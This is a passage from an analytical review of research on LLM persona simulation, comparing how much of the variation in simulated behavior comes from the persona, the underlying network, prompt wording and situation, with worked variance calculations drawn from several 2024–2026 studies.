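The ADHD sweep has the same structure. The researchers wrote personas at three well-separated levels of ADHD symptoms and then measured those symptoms. Placing the personas further apart necessarily increased the persona's share of the variance. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues list the reliance on one diagnosis as a limitation and say that other characteristics, including decision-making, remain untested.

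Their statistical model also makes the networks look more alike than they were. It adds together the effects of persona, network and wording, and has no term for the interaction between persona and network. Any such interaction therefore goes into the residual, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret as fluctuation between conversations under identical conditions. The average questionnaire scores of two of the networks show that the interaction exists:

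| | Low | Moderate | High | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.4 | 15.7 | 29.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT OSS | 0.8 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 17.2 |

GPT OSS scored 6.4 points above Claude when playing the moderate persona and slightly below it when playing the other two. With about 150 replies in each cell, chance does not plausibly explain a gap of that size. Averaging over the personas shrinks the difference to 1.7 points, and these averages determine the network's share of the variance.

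Extending the calculation to all seven networks and the three assigned personas gives an interaction variance of about 3.3, compared with 0.5 between the network averages. Most of the difference between networks was therefore specific to particular personas, and the network's 0.3% share of the variance excludes it. The interaction is still less than 2% of the total variance, so the persona would explain far more than the network even if the interaction were added to the network's share.

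A small share of the variance can still matter to someone using the models. The judges gave GPT 5.1's moderate persona an average rating of 18.6 and Llama's high persona 16.5. A researcher who asked Llama for a severe case would, on average, have received a milder one than a researcher who asked GPT 5.1 for a moderate case.

The effect of wording also depended on the persona. With ratings out of 7, the moderate persona's average questionnaire score was 15.1, compared with 21.1 and 19.3 for the other two wordings. But the high persona scored higher with this version, at 30.1 compared with 28.2 and 28.6. These opposite effects partly cancel when each wording's scores are averaged across personas.

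The networks may have been following the text as written. The researchers intended the three wordings to be equivalent, but the numerical version of the moderate persona describes "mild" symptoms, rated 3 out of 7, that cause only minor disruption, while the other two mention forgotten appointments and missed deadlines. This is as much a difference in persona as in wording.

### The case for a persona that controls its own trait

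A defender of the persona view can reply that control over a named trait is useful. Somebody who trains tutors on simulated students needs the severe cases to look severe, whichever network simulates them, and a network could have failed to follow the description or reverted to its default character. In about 2,000 single-turn conversations, no questionnaire for the low persona scored above 8 and none for the high persona scored below 21. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues present this stability as a prerequisite for simulating people, which is a more modest claim than that the persona explains behavior in general.

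The control may be weaker when the trait is only one detail among many. The ADHD descriptions consisted almost entirely of symptoms, but Zhou and colleagues inserted single trait statements into full biographical profiles. In networks without assistant training, the statements kept only 2 to 10% of the effect they had on their own. Effects that small are sensitive to rounding in the computation, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

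Control over a trait does not make the portrayal accurate either. Zhou and colleagues compared networks with American survey data and found that the networks reproduced the direction of the differences between groups only 57 to 70% of the time, whereas two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time.

### Traits that the description does not name

Neither measure in the ADHD sweep shows how a network would perform on a task that requires attention, because telling a story about missing a deadline is different from missing one. Other studies have compared networks' self-reports with their behavior and found that personas affect the self-reports more reliably.

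*The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested whether a statistical model could predict from a language model's output whether it had been given a persona with a particular trait or no persona. Self-reported traits reliably predicted the persona under all three prompting methods. Measures of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and risk-taking mostly did not. The comparison somewhat favors the self-reports, because the statistical model used six self-reported traits together but only one behavioral measure at a time.

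In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models behave as they say they intend to. The researchers gave 11 models 30 varied personas and asked about specific intentions, such as flipping cards carefully in a gambling game. The models then did the task in a separate conversation. For comparison, the researchers also ran the models without personas, varying only the sampling settings and the system prompt.

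The personas made the questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but did little to make behavior match those answers. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behavior rose from −0.07 without the personas to 0.09 with them. On an honesty task, the correlation between attitude and behavior fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The personas did not create a positive link between self-report and behavior in any model that had lacked one.

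These correlations give a strong reason not to substitute a questionnaire for observing the network's behavior, so we cannot treat the 92.3% for self-reported symptoms as a figure for behavior. However, the correlations do not measure the persona's share of the variance in behavior, because they would still be low if a persona changed behavior a great deal in ways that the questionnaire misses.

### Agreement between networks

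The persona view also implies that if models learn their characters from similar writing, a persona should have similar effects in each model, including on traits its description doesn't mention. A researcher can test this without decomposing variance.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found this kind of agreement when it induced personality traits in networks and measured the change in their accuracy on six benchmarks. Personas consistently improved instruction-following and often made mathematics and complex reasoning worse. Personas low in openness or extraversion reasoned less well in every architecture tested. However, persona effects can share a direction across networks and still be small compared with the differences between networks. If one network is far better at mathematics than another, that difference can account for most of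 the variance in accuracy even though the same persona lowers both scores.

Rankings of prompted personas by safety risk also agree across network families. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96, but the rankings did not carry over when researchers induced the personas by altering the network's internal activations.

The sizes of the effects can also differ when the rankings agree. Zhou and colleagues used the persona effects measured in one small open network to predict those in another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that personas have no effect. The median score was 0.47. Predictions based on the same network before its further training scored 0.62 to 0.79, even with a single multiplier for all attributes. These networks therefore shared much of a persona's effect, but a researcher who needed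 its size in a particular network would still have had to measure it there.

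## The view that the network explains more than the persona

A persona description leaves most of a character's behavior open. The bio of a market analyst may not specify how long her posts should be, which phrases she overuses or how readily she gives in to an argument. The network's output in these cases depends on its training. On this view, training produces tendencies that persist under any character and show most clearly in behavior the description does not mention. Measurements of such behavior should therefore show a large V(network) and a small V(persona).

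### Habits that survive a change of character

Language models have well-documented habits of word choice. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that correctly identified which of five chatbots had written a text in 97.1% of cases. Traces of the original chatbot remained after another language model had rewritten, translated or summarized the text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found that such traces weaken as the wording changes but can still be used to distinguish variants adapted from a single network.

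Personas also fail to change some behavior that one would expect them to. In *The Personality Illusion*, telling networks to be agreeable did not clearly make them more sycophantic. Kocielnik and colleagues found that networks' behavior on a test of implicit bias repeated almost perfectly from one conversation to the next, which they attribute to training. Sycophancy did not repeat at all, so training does not determine every behavior that a persona description leaves out.

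*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, gave 14 networks 50 personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The networks still did significantly worse than people when the task was to give different answers from one another. Because the networks share this weakness, it would add little to V(network).

The choice of network can also matter more than the persona when a network writes in someone else's voice. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two language models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, and an automated system estimated the probability of a monetary remedy. For a given complaint, systematic differences between the two models accounted for 47% of the variance in that probability, while persona effects common to both models accounted for 1.6%. Another 39% combined differences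 in paraphrase with any persona effects specific to one model, so the persona's full share could be larger.

The phrase "any character" is probably too strong. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) concludes that training ties networks only loosely to their default assistant character and that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users can pull them away from it.

The persona should also explain more than the network when its description mentions the behavior. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. With the network held fixed, an agent whose persona told it to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and one whose persona was designed to explain things averaged 261. Changing the network under the default persona gave a narrower range, from 92 to 216 words. The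 persona files specified how the agents should write, so the pattern fits both views, though each condition had only one agent.

### A simulated site with rotating networks

Roytburg and Ippolito also took their personas from Moltbook, but they measured how many comments an agent's posts attract, which no bio specifies. Each persona consisted of a real Moltbook agent's name, its bio and up to five of its old posts. Five open networks with 20 to 32 billion parameters played the personas: Qwen3-32B, Magistral-Small, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-4-31B. The prompts never named the network behind an agent.

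Every agent published one post at the start, and the simulation then ran for 100 steps. In each step, a random 30% of the agents took a turn. Each of these agents saw a summary of its recent activity and a feed of posts, and could read a thread, write a comment or publish a post. The feed favored recent and much-discussed posts, with random noise so that agents did not all see the same list. The researchers ran 100 simulations with two networks and 20 agents, 90 with three networks and 30 agents, and 24 with four networks and 40 agents.

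Within a run, each persona ran on only one network, so a single run could not separate the two. Suppose that network A plays a group of poets, network B plays a group of traders, and the poets get more comments. Either the network or the persona could be the reason. Rotation solves this by swapping the groups in another run, as in this invented example of comments per post:

| | Poets | Traders |
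|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 12 (network A) | 6 (network B) |
| Run 2 | 10 (network B) | 8 (network A) |

Network A averages 10 and network B averages 8. Each network has played both groups, so the poets' popularity raises both averages equally, and the difference of 2 is due to the network. By the same calculation, the poets average 11 and the traders average 7. Running every persona on every network at once would also separate the effects, but it would fill the site with duplicate characters.

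In the real simulations, the same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss played it and 8.9 when Magistral did.

### How much of the variance the network explained

The researchers then regressed comments per post on either the network alone or the persona alone, using one row for each agent in each run. R-squared is the share of the variance in comments per post that each regression accounts for.

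| R-squared | Two networks | Three networks | Four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, fitted | 10.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| Persona, fitted | 8.6% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Network, cross-validated | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Persona, cross-validated | 7% | 3% | −7% |

The fitted values favor the persona somewhat, because a regression with 43 personas has many averages to adjust and so fits more of the chance variation. Cross-validation removes this advantage by testing predictions on rows that were not used to fit the regression. Roytburg and Ippolito divided the rows into five parts and predicted each part with a regression fitted to the other four.

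Cross-validated R-squared is one minus the ratio of the predictions' squared error to the squared error of guessing the average every time. It is negative when the predictions do worse than that guess. In the runs with four networks, predicting from the persona gave a squared error about 7% larger than guessing the average. Each persona appeared in at most 24 of these runs, so its estimated average was noisy, and the noise outweighed whatever real difference the average captured. The negative R-squared does not mean that the persona had no effect or that it contributed negative variance.

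The persona predicted comments as well as the network did when there were two networks, so the network was the better predictor only in the larger mixtures. The fitted and cross-validated figures have different denominators because the researchers rescaled the scores within each run before cross-validating, which removed differences between busy and quiet runs.

To check whether one unusual network produced the result, the researchers left out each network in turn, along with every run that contained it. They did this for the runs with two and three networks:

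| Left out | Two networks: network | Two networks: persona | Three networks: network | Three networks: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen | 6.2% | 12.4% | 19.2% | 14.2% |
| gpt-oss | 11.7% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Magistral | 25.2% | 9.2% | 18.8% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4 | 2.3% | 13.3% | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemma | 8.1% | 7.8% | 18.9% | 6.8% |

The persona explains more than the network in three of the ten reduced datasets, yet Roytburg and Ippolito report that "model selection" explains more than the persona in all ten. Their measure of model selection, which ranges from 14.0% to 40.8%, combines the agent's own network with the identity of the other networks in the run. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the mixture of networks matters on a site, but it counts the effects of the other networks as effects of the agent's own.

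A classifier also identified which network generated a single post or comment with 92% accuracy, and with 90% accuracy for personas absent from its training data.

### Comments also depend on the readers

Other agents, running on the same few networks, write the comments a post receives, so these comments are not strictly the author's behavior. In the runs with two networks, Magistral's agents commented on gpt-oss's posts 42% more than random mixing would predict, while Qwen's did so only 16% more. People, or agents running on other networks, might have different preferences. The persona's 92.3% in the ADHD sweep came from the networks' own questionnaire answers, so the two studies measured different outcomes as well as getting different results.

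The choice to measure comments per post also matters. When Roytburg and Ippolito counted total comments in the runs with two networks, the persona explained more than the network. They attribute this to some personas posting more often, which brings in more comments regardless of what they post. Dividing by the number of posts therefore makes sense for measuring how attractive a post is. But how often a persona posts is also behavior, and the persona influenced it in these runs.

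The simulation limited the same kind of difference between networks by temporarily blocking a network's agents from posting whenever they exceeded their equal share of posts by five percentage points. Without this limit, GLM-4 wrote 74 to 83% of all posts. In a test with three networks, removing the limit reduced comments on gpt-oss's posts from 27% above the level expected by chance to 52% below it, and GLM-4 attracted the most comments. Flooding a site with posts is also a network habit, so this result does not support the persona as the explanation, but it does show that the site's rules affected which network attracted the most comments.

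The feed had a similar influence. Qwen's preference for gpt-oss disappeared when all agents saw the same strictly ranked feed and grew when the feed was nearly random. The researchers take the second result as evidence that the ranking did not create gpt-oss's advantage.

Agents on a shared site also influence one another. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of one network discuss how to divide a budget for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted more than those of copies given the same private instructions that did not talk. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group of interacting agents counts as one observation. By that standard, the 838 rows from the runs with four networks represent 24 observations. Those runs also used only two random seeds to choose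 and divide the personas.

### Why the share rose with the number of networks

Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that network effects strengthen as more networks are added. However, the runs with more networks also had more agents and a different mix of networks. The popular gpt-oss was in 40 of the 100 runs with two networks, 54 of the 90 with three and all 24 with four. Whether an agent ran on gpt-oss explained 0.8%, 9.3% and 28.8% of the variance respectively. Most of the 31.7% with four networks therefore reflects the gap between gpt-oss and the other three.

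A constant advantage would look larger in a mixture of more networks. Suppose that a gpt-oss post always drew twice as many comments as any other post, and every network posted equally often. Then gpt-oss would receive two-thirds of the comments against one rival, half against two and 40% against three, which is 33%, 50% and 60% above an equal share. The observed shares were roughly 30%, 50% and 93% above an equal share, so a constant advantage fits the runs with two and three networks but not those with four. In other groups of four networks, the share was 68 to 84% above equal, which also exceeds the predicted 60%. Some of the increase may be real, although weaker rivals or the larger group could also explain it.

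Which network was least popular depended on which others were included. Magistral came last in 23 of the 24 runs that excluded Gemma. Gemma came last in 30 of another 39 runs, which included it and three other networks.

Five networks are also too few to say much about networks in general. Singh and colleagues give a similar warning about their variance estimate for simulated users, which rests on four characters. In the leave-one-out check, removing one network could lower the network's share from 10.2% to 2.3% or raise it to 25.2%. These shares are R-squared values for the chosen networks, not estimates of V(network). An estimate of V(network) would have only three degrees of freedom in the runs with four networks.

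Roytburg and Ippolito overreach when they conclude that a character's posts vary more with the network than with the role. They argue that over 90% of the variance lies within personas, but that variance also includes differences between runs, interactions and chance. Even with persona, network and run in the regression, 51 to 59% of the variance remained unexplained.

### The persona in the text

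The agents' writing still reflected their personas, even though persona explained only a small share of the variance in the comments. A classifier picked the right persona out of 43 for 33% of individual posts and comments, 14 times the rate expected by chance, and it performed well above chance for every network.

Personas were much easier to identify from all of an agent's posts in a run taken together, with 73% accuracy compared with 80% for the network. With one method of representing the posts' meaning, the persona was easier to identify than the network, at 83% against 79%. With a method designed to capture style, accuracy was 22% for the persona and 76% for the network. The persona seems to have mainly determined the subject of the agents' posts, and the network their style.

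*Form Without Function* (2026) proposes a similar division for the real Moltbook. It attributes the agents' uniform vocabulary and sycophantic tone to the underlying models because both persisted when the site's instructions changed. However, it describes instructions as the main influence on behavior overall.

The writing style that attracted comments was closest to gpt-oss's, and gpt-oss also wrote longer posts. Adjusting for length roughly halved its advantage in comments in the runs with four networks. Once the regression included both length and style, the network's identity explained almost nothing more. This supports the idea that the network has its effect through writing habits, but it suggests that a persona with detailed instructions on length and style might reduce the network's share of the variance. The Moltbook bios were a weak test of this because they mostly described interests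 and roles.

### The direction of the effect

The best reply to these objections is that the direction of the effects hardly changed. In 86 of the 94 two- or three-network runs that included gpt-oss, every other network commented on its posts more than chance would predict. The average effect was positive for every seed. Within a seed, rotating the networks over the personas never reversed the average preference for gpt-oss or the average avoidance of Magistral. The preference for gpt-oss was already present in the first quarter of the comments and weakened later, so a self-reinforcing early lead cannot explain it.

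That consistency is good evidence that gpt-oss's posts attracted these readers under many personas, as the network view predicts. It does not show how large the network's share would be with other networks, other readers or another way of counting comments.

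## The view that wording, situation and interaction outweigh both

A third view is that asking whether behavior comes from the network or the persona leaves out the biggest influences on it, which are the situation the character faces, the wording of the prompt, and how these combine with a particular network and persona. A sweep can divide the variance only among the things it varies. Every network in the ADHD sweep narrated a workday and filled in the same questionnaire, so differences between situations could not account for any of the variance.

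In its strongest form, this view is that a persona has no effect of its own. The words "tolerates risk" might shift answers a lot with one model and prompt and hardly at all with another model and prompt, and the average shift would describe neither case.

Personality psychologists have made a similar argument about people. *Personas Are Not People* cites research showing that a person's behavior varies more across situations than people vary from one another. A resident who distrusts the authorities may ignore a flood warning texted by the city, yet leave at once when a neighbor knocks on the door. The profile "distrusts authorities" would predict only the first reaction.

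Situation may affect language models less than it affects people. *Personas Are Not People* reports tests in which simulated people with fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation, varying far less than real people do. The claim that situation matters more therefore needs evidence from language models themselves.

### Police officers in different situations

The most direct evidence comes from *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which used situational judgment tests, in which respondents read about a realistic problem and choose which of several actions they would take. Experts wrote 20 scenarios that a police officer might face, and a language model produced variations on them, for a total of 4,000. Each scenario has six reasonable actions, one for each trait in a standard personality model: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotionality, extraversion,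 honesty-humility and openness.

The personas were fictional police officers, each with a life history, demographic details and one of eight styles, such as the authoritarian "Tough Cop" or the lazy "Avoider". The researchers collected five replies for each pairing of persona and scenario and kept the most common one, which gave them 150,000 answers.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.936 | 38.9% |
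| Persona | 0.090 | 3.7% |
| Residual | 1.378 | 57.3% |

The scenario accounts for ten times as much variance as the persona. Much of this is unsurprising, because a traffic stop and a mental health crisis call for different actions whoever is on duty. Similarly, the difficulty of exam questions can account for much of the variance in marks without making the pupils any more alike.

Adding varied situations to a sweep lowers the persona's share of the variance even if personas shift the answers as much as before. Suppose personas contribute 10 points of variance within one scenario and noise contributes another 10, so the persona's share is 50%. If the analyst pools many such scenarios, and their averages have a variance of 80, the persona's share drops to 10%.

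A 3.7% share also doesn't prevent a researcher from telling the personas apart. If all personas face the same 150 scenarios, only the residual counts as error. Averaging reduces it to 1.378/150 = 0.009, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.090/(0.090 + 0.009) = 0.91. With 15 scenarios the coefficient would be only 0.49, which is a good reason not to judge a persona from a handful of situations.

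Yost and colleagues caution that the persona's figure is a lower bound. Their statistical model has no term for the interaction between persona and scenario, so the residual includes effects such as any tendency of the Tough Cop to behave unusually in a mental health crisis. They argue that the residual is not just chance, because only 5.3% of the sets of five replies ended in a tie for the most common answer. But a three-to-two split also suggests a lot of chance variation, and it doesn't count as a tie. The five replies could have shown how much of the residual was noise, but the researchers reduced them to one before the analysis. The interaction could be anything from a small part of the 57.3% residual to most of it.

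The scoring is a bigger problem. Calculating a variance requires numbers, but the six actions have no natural order. The study coded the traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order, and the total variance in the table is close to what those codes would produce from the reported mix of answers. On this scale, switching from an agreeable action (0) to a conscientious one (1) is a step of one, but switching from a conscientious action to an honest one (4) is a step of three, which counts nine times as much once squared.

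This probably understates the persona's share of the variance. In the study's other results, personas differed most in how often they chose conscientious and agreeable actions, which are adjacent on the scale. Personas that chose more of one generally chose fewer of the other. Numbering the traits differently would change all the percentages, so the exact ratio of scenario to persona means little.

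The personas also shared an occupation, which limited how much they could differ, and the analysis did not compare networks. The study supports the claim that situations matter a great deal, but cannot show that they matter more than the choice of network.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* avoids the coding problem because its three remedies have a natural order. Its personas are the writing styles of people who complain to a bank, so they belong to the user. Changing the facts of a complaint, for instance by adding a documented bank error, moved the decisions of three AI systems 49 to 387 times as much as changing the complainant's style did. One would hope for such a large effect of the situation in a system that decides complaints.

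### A figure about people, not networks

People sometimes support this view by saying that persona variables explain less than 10% of the variance. That figure comes from *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) and describes human annotators.

Hu and Collier found that human ratings, too, varied more with the text being rated than with recorded facts about the rater. They analysed ten datasets in which people had rated short texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Facts about the raters, such as age, gender and sometimes political attitudes, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings, while differences between the texts explained roughly 20 to 70%.

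The result depends heavily on the question. Hu and Collier ran a similar analysis on how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election and found that persona variables explained 72% of the variance.

The share of variance that attributes explain in people's answers also can't be used as an estimate of the share in a language model's. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as these respondents. The attributes explained 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in the participants' own answers.

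Real people who share an age, country and set of values still disagree with each other, whereas the networks tended to give the answer typical of the profile. When Suchecki and Florès tested repeated runs, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation that the attributes left unexplained in people, too little to restore the missing variety. Applying the human figure to these networks would therefore greatly underestimate the persona's effect.

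### Prompts that ought to be interchangeable

A language model receives the persona as text, along with other text whose wording the researcher had to choose. If two wordings mean the same thing, any difference between the answers is what psychologists call an artifact, an effect of the measurement itself.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured such artifacts on the same scale as the effect of the persona. They tested 13 open networks with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two personality questionnaires. One covers the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, and the other covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They used five personas and wrote or borrowed five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt:

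- the wording of the persona description
- the instruction that explains the task
- the wording of the questionnaire item, such as "is talkative" or "has a lot to say"
- the symbols for the five answers, such as 1 to 5, A to E or I to V

Crossing all the factors gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 prompts for each item in each network. The researchers recorded the probability that the network assigned to each of the five answers rather than sampling replies, so each prompt produced a distribution of answers.

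They compared distributions with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability that one has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Take an invented item for which a network gives these probabilities:

| | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers labeled 1 to 5 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Answers labeled A to E | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Turning the first row into the second means moving 30% of the probability down one step, from "agree" to "neutral", and 20% down one step, from "strongly agree" to "agree". The distance is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, or half a step on the answer scale. For a fixed persona and item on the Big Five questionnaire, the distance between the answers to two supposedly equivalent prompts averaged 0.50 steps in the most stable model and 1.05 in the least stable.

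### The artifact share

To compare artifacts with personas, Schwager and colleagues split the squared distances among the five parts of the prompt, much as an analysis of variance splits squared differences between scores. An invented case with two personas and two sets of symbols shows how it works. For simplicity, the network puts all its probability on one answer each time:

| | Labeled 1 to 5 | Labeled A to E |
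|---|---|---|
| Sociable persona | 5 | 3 |
| Shy persona | 4 | 2 |

The six distances between pairs of cells are 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 2. Their squares sum to 20, and dividing by the number of cells, 4, gives a total variation of 5. The analyst then calculates how much variation remains when the persona is held constant. The sociable persona's two answers differ by 2, which contributes 2²/2 = 2, and the shy persona contributes another 2. That leaves 4 of the original 5, so the persona explains 1/5, or 20%. Holding the symbols constant leaves 1 of the 5, so the symbols explain 80%.

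The artifact share is the variation explained by the parts that should not matter, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation explained by the persona. Here it is 80/(80 + 20) = 80%. The choice of symbols moved the answers twice as far as the choice of persona, but it explains four times as much variation because variance is calculated from squared distances.

In the real experiment, the artifact share exceeded 50% for a substantial proportion of items. The smallest models barely responded to the persona. Its effect grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters, artifacts explained more variance than the persona did for some items. On the questionnaire about narcissism and similar traits, the median artifact share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

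The artifact share adds up the effects of four kinds of artifact and compares the sum with one persona effect, so it can exceed 50% even when no single artifact matters more than the persona. If all five parts of the prompt mattered equally, the share would be 80%. The measure also leaves out interactions, such as a set of symbols that changes the answers of only one persona. Schwager and colleagues report that much of the variation remained unexplained for this reason.

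Changing the instruction or the answer symbols usually affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the symbols. This helps to explain why earlier sweeps found so little effect of wording. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attributed 0.5% of the variance in questionnaire scores to wording, but they reworded only the persona description. Luz de Araujo and Roth also reworded only the persona description when they compared real personas with paraphrases of "helpful assistant".

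### How far the wording result reaches

The personas in Schwager and colleagues' experiment may have had little to do with the traits being measured. One is Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga, mentors people in her community and puts off reviewing her finances. The questionnaire includes a question about whether she is talkative, which her description doesn't clearly answer. When a description leaves the answer open, the format of the question can easily determine it. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that such thin descriptions may have made the artifacts look more dominant.

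The ADHD sweep had the opposite design. Its personas consisted almost entirely of the symptoms that the questionnaire covered. Together, the two studies suggest that the persona's share of the variance depends largely on how much the description reveals about the trait.

Some of the prompts treated as equivalent also differ in meaning. One instruction tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, while another introduces a psychological evaluation and doesn't mention the description. A model that followed both instructions would have reason to stay closer to its persona under the first. Part of what the study counts as an artifact of the instruction may therefore be a sensible response to a different request. This explanation doesn't apply to the answer symbols, because labeling the options A to E instead of 1 to 5 gives the model no reason to rate Antonia as more or less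 talkative.

Reading answers from the probability of the first token also has limits, because it can disagree with what a network writes when it answers freely. Most of the networks gave 10 to 15% of their probability to tokens that were not valid answers, and two gave more than 30%. The researchers removed this share and rescaled the rest. They did not test large commercial networks, and without a group of human respondents they could not tell how much of this sensitivity people share.

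Averaging each persona's answers over all the prompt variants would remove much of the influence of any one phrasing. Nobody has yet shown that the averaged answers are accurate. Schwager and colleagues propose testing this but did not do so.

### How training changes a persona's effect

If a persona's effect depends on the network, measurements from one network should be a poor guide to another. The before-and-after comparison by Zhou and colleagues tests this. It covered 57 attributes, from risk tolerance to religious belief. The networks had 7 to 9 billion parameters and always had to choose between two answers, A and B.

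The researchers measured preferences in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to that of choosing B. For example, if A is a risky job and B a safe one, a model told that it tolerates risk might choose A with a probability of 73%, a log odds of 1. If told that it avoids risk, it might choose A with a probability of 27%, a log odds of −1. The effect of the attribute is the difference between the two log odds, 2.

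A gain is the number by which training multiplies a persona's effect. If a change of persona has an effect of 2 before training and 3 after, the gain is 3/2 = 1.5. The gain depends on both the attribute and the pair of networks compared. Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate gain for each attribute in each of three kinds of task, 171 in all, and compared them with shared scaling, which uses one multiplier for all attributes and tasks.

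In OLMo-3, training strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. On new questions, separate gains removed about 8% of the squared error that shared scaling left in OLMo-3. The improvement in Qwen2.5 was smaller but statistically significant. In the other five pairs, the evidence that separate gains helped was weaker or absent.

### Why borrowed gains failed

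With seven pairs, there are 42 ways to apply one pair's gains to another. Zhou and colleagues gave each target network its own persona effects from before training and borrowed only the gains. In the main test, they allowed one adjustment, multiplying all the borrowed gains by a single number, the amplitude.

They show with a small constructed case how such borrowing can fail even when the gains look alike. The attribute names here are added for illustration:

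| | Gain in the source | Gain in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Religious belief | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Suppose each attribute had an effect of 1 in the target before training, so the effects afterwards are 0.9 and 1.1. Shared scaling predicts 1 for both and is wrong by 0.1 on each. The best amplitude for the borrowed gains is 0.98, which gives predictions of 1.08 and 0.88. These are wrong by about 0.18 and 0.22, so the squared error is roughly four times that of shared scaling.

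The correlation between the two sets of gains, computed without subtracting their means, is 0.98 because all four gains are close to 1. But the prediction depends on how the gains differ from 1, and the two sets differ from it in opposite directions.

Similarly, borrowed gains predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of the 42 real transfers. OLMo-3's own gains improved its predictions by 3.1 points, where a point is 1% of the total squared size of the effects. Gains borrowed from the other pairs worsened its predictions by 1.8 points on average.

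A second method fitted two numbers to the target, one for the general level of the gains and one for the differences between attributes. It could set the second number to zero, which discards the borrowed pattern and leaves shared scaling, so it avoided significant losses. However, its median improvement over shared scaling was only 0.03 points. Most of the apparent benefit of borrowing came from adjusting the general level with the target's own data.

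These results are informative mainly for OLMo-3 and, to a lesser extent, Qwen2.5. When a network's own gains hardly improve on shared scaling, a borrowed pattern is unlikely to help much either, so its failure to help is weak evidence about whether patterns transfer. The 42 transfers are also not independent, because all the pairs answered the same questions and two of them, Tülu and Llama-3.1, started from the same network.

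### Persona effects under other prompts

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect to changing the network. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompt, newly fitted gains predicted better than old gains with one amplitude in all six pairs. Changing only the worked examples at the start of the prompt did less harm, and the old gains still predicted better than shared scaling in four of the six pairs. Measuring again with 64 questions per attribute, a number at which updated gains did better than borrowed ones, takes about 36,700 prompts for each pair.

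An attribute's effect can also depend on the rest of the persona. For each question, Suchecki and Florès removed from the personas the attribute that had most influenced the answers. On 13 of the 15 questions, the attribute that had ranked second then became the main influence. A researcher who tested that second attribute only in full personas would have underestimated how much it could influence the answers.

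This evidence supports the claim that a persona's effect changes with the network and the prompt. It does not show that interaction outweighs the persona's average effect, because Zhou and colleagues did not divide the variance into components. In the ADHD sweep, the interaction between persona and network accounted for less than 2% of the total variance, although using personas that named the trait probably kept this share small.

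Zhou and colleagues' results also count against the extreme version of the view, that a persona has no effect of its own. Their direct predictions from one network to another had a median score of 0.47, clearly better than assuming that personas have no effect. The whole study covers small open networks making forced choices, so it leaves open how well persona effects carry over to longer, freely written replies.

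## Which personas the result applies to, and how to sample them

Every share of variance depends on which networks and personas the researchers chose. In the worked example of three networks and four personas, suppose another researcher runs the same networks with more extreme personas, so that every persona effect doubles and nothing else changes. The persona component then quadruples, because variance is calculated from squared distances.

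| Component | Original personas | Persona effects doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 83.3 (24%) | 83.3 (12%) |
| Persona | 111.1 (33%) | 444.4 (66%) |
| Interaction | 46.7 (14%) | 46.7 (7%) |
| Noise | 100 (29%) | 100 (15%) |

The network's share falls from 24% to 12% although no network has changed. In a real sweep, the interaction would probably grow too, because networks can differ more in how they play an extreme character. That would reduce the network's share further.

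The choice of networks has the same effect. If the network effects were twice as large, with the original personas, the network component would be 333.3. Its share would rise to 56%, and the persona share would fall from 33% to 19%.

Doubling the persona effects reduces the networks' share of the variance but doesn't make the networks harder to rank. The generalizability coefficient, which concerns only ranking, stays at 0.83, while the dependability coefficient, which also concerns the level of the scores, drops from 0.65 to 0.39.

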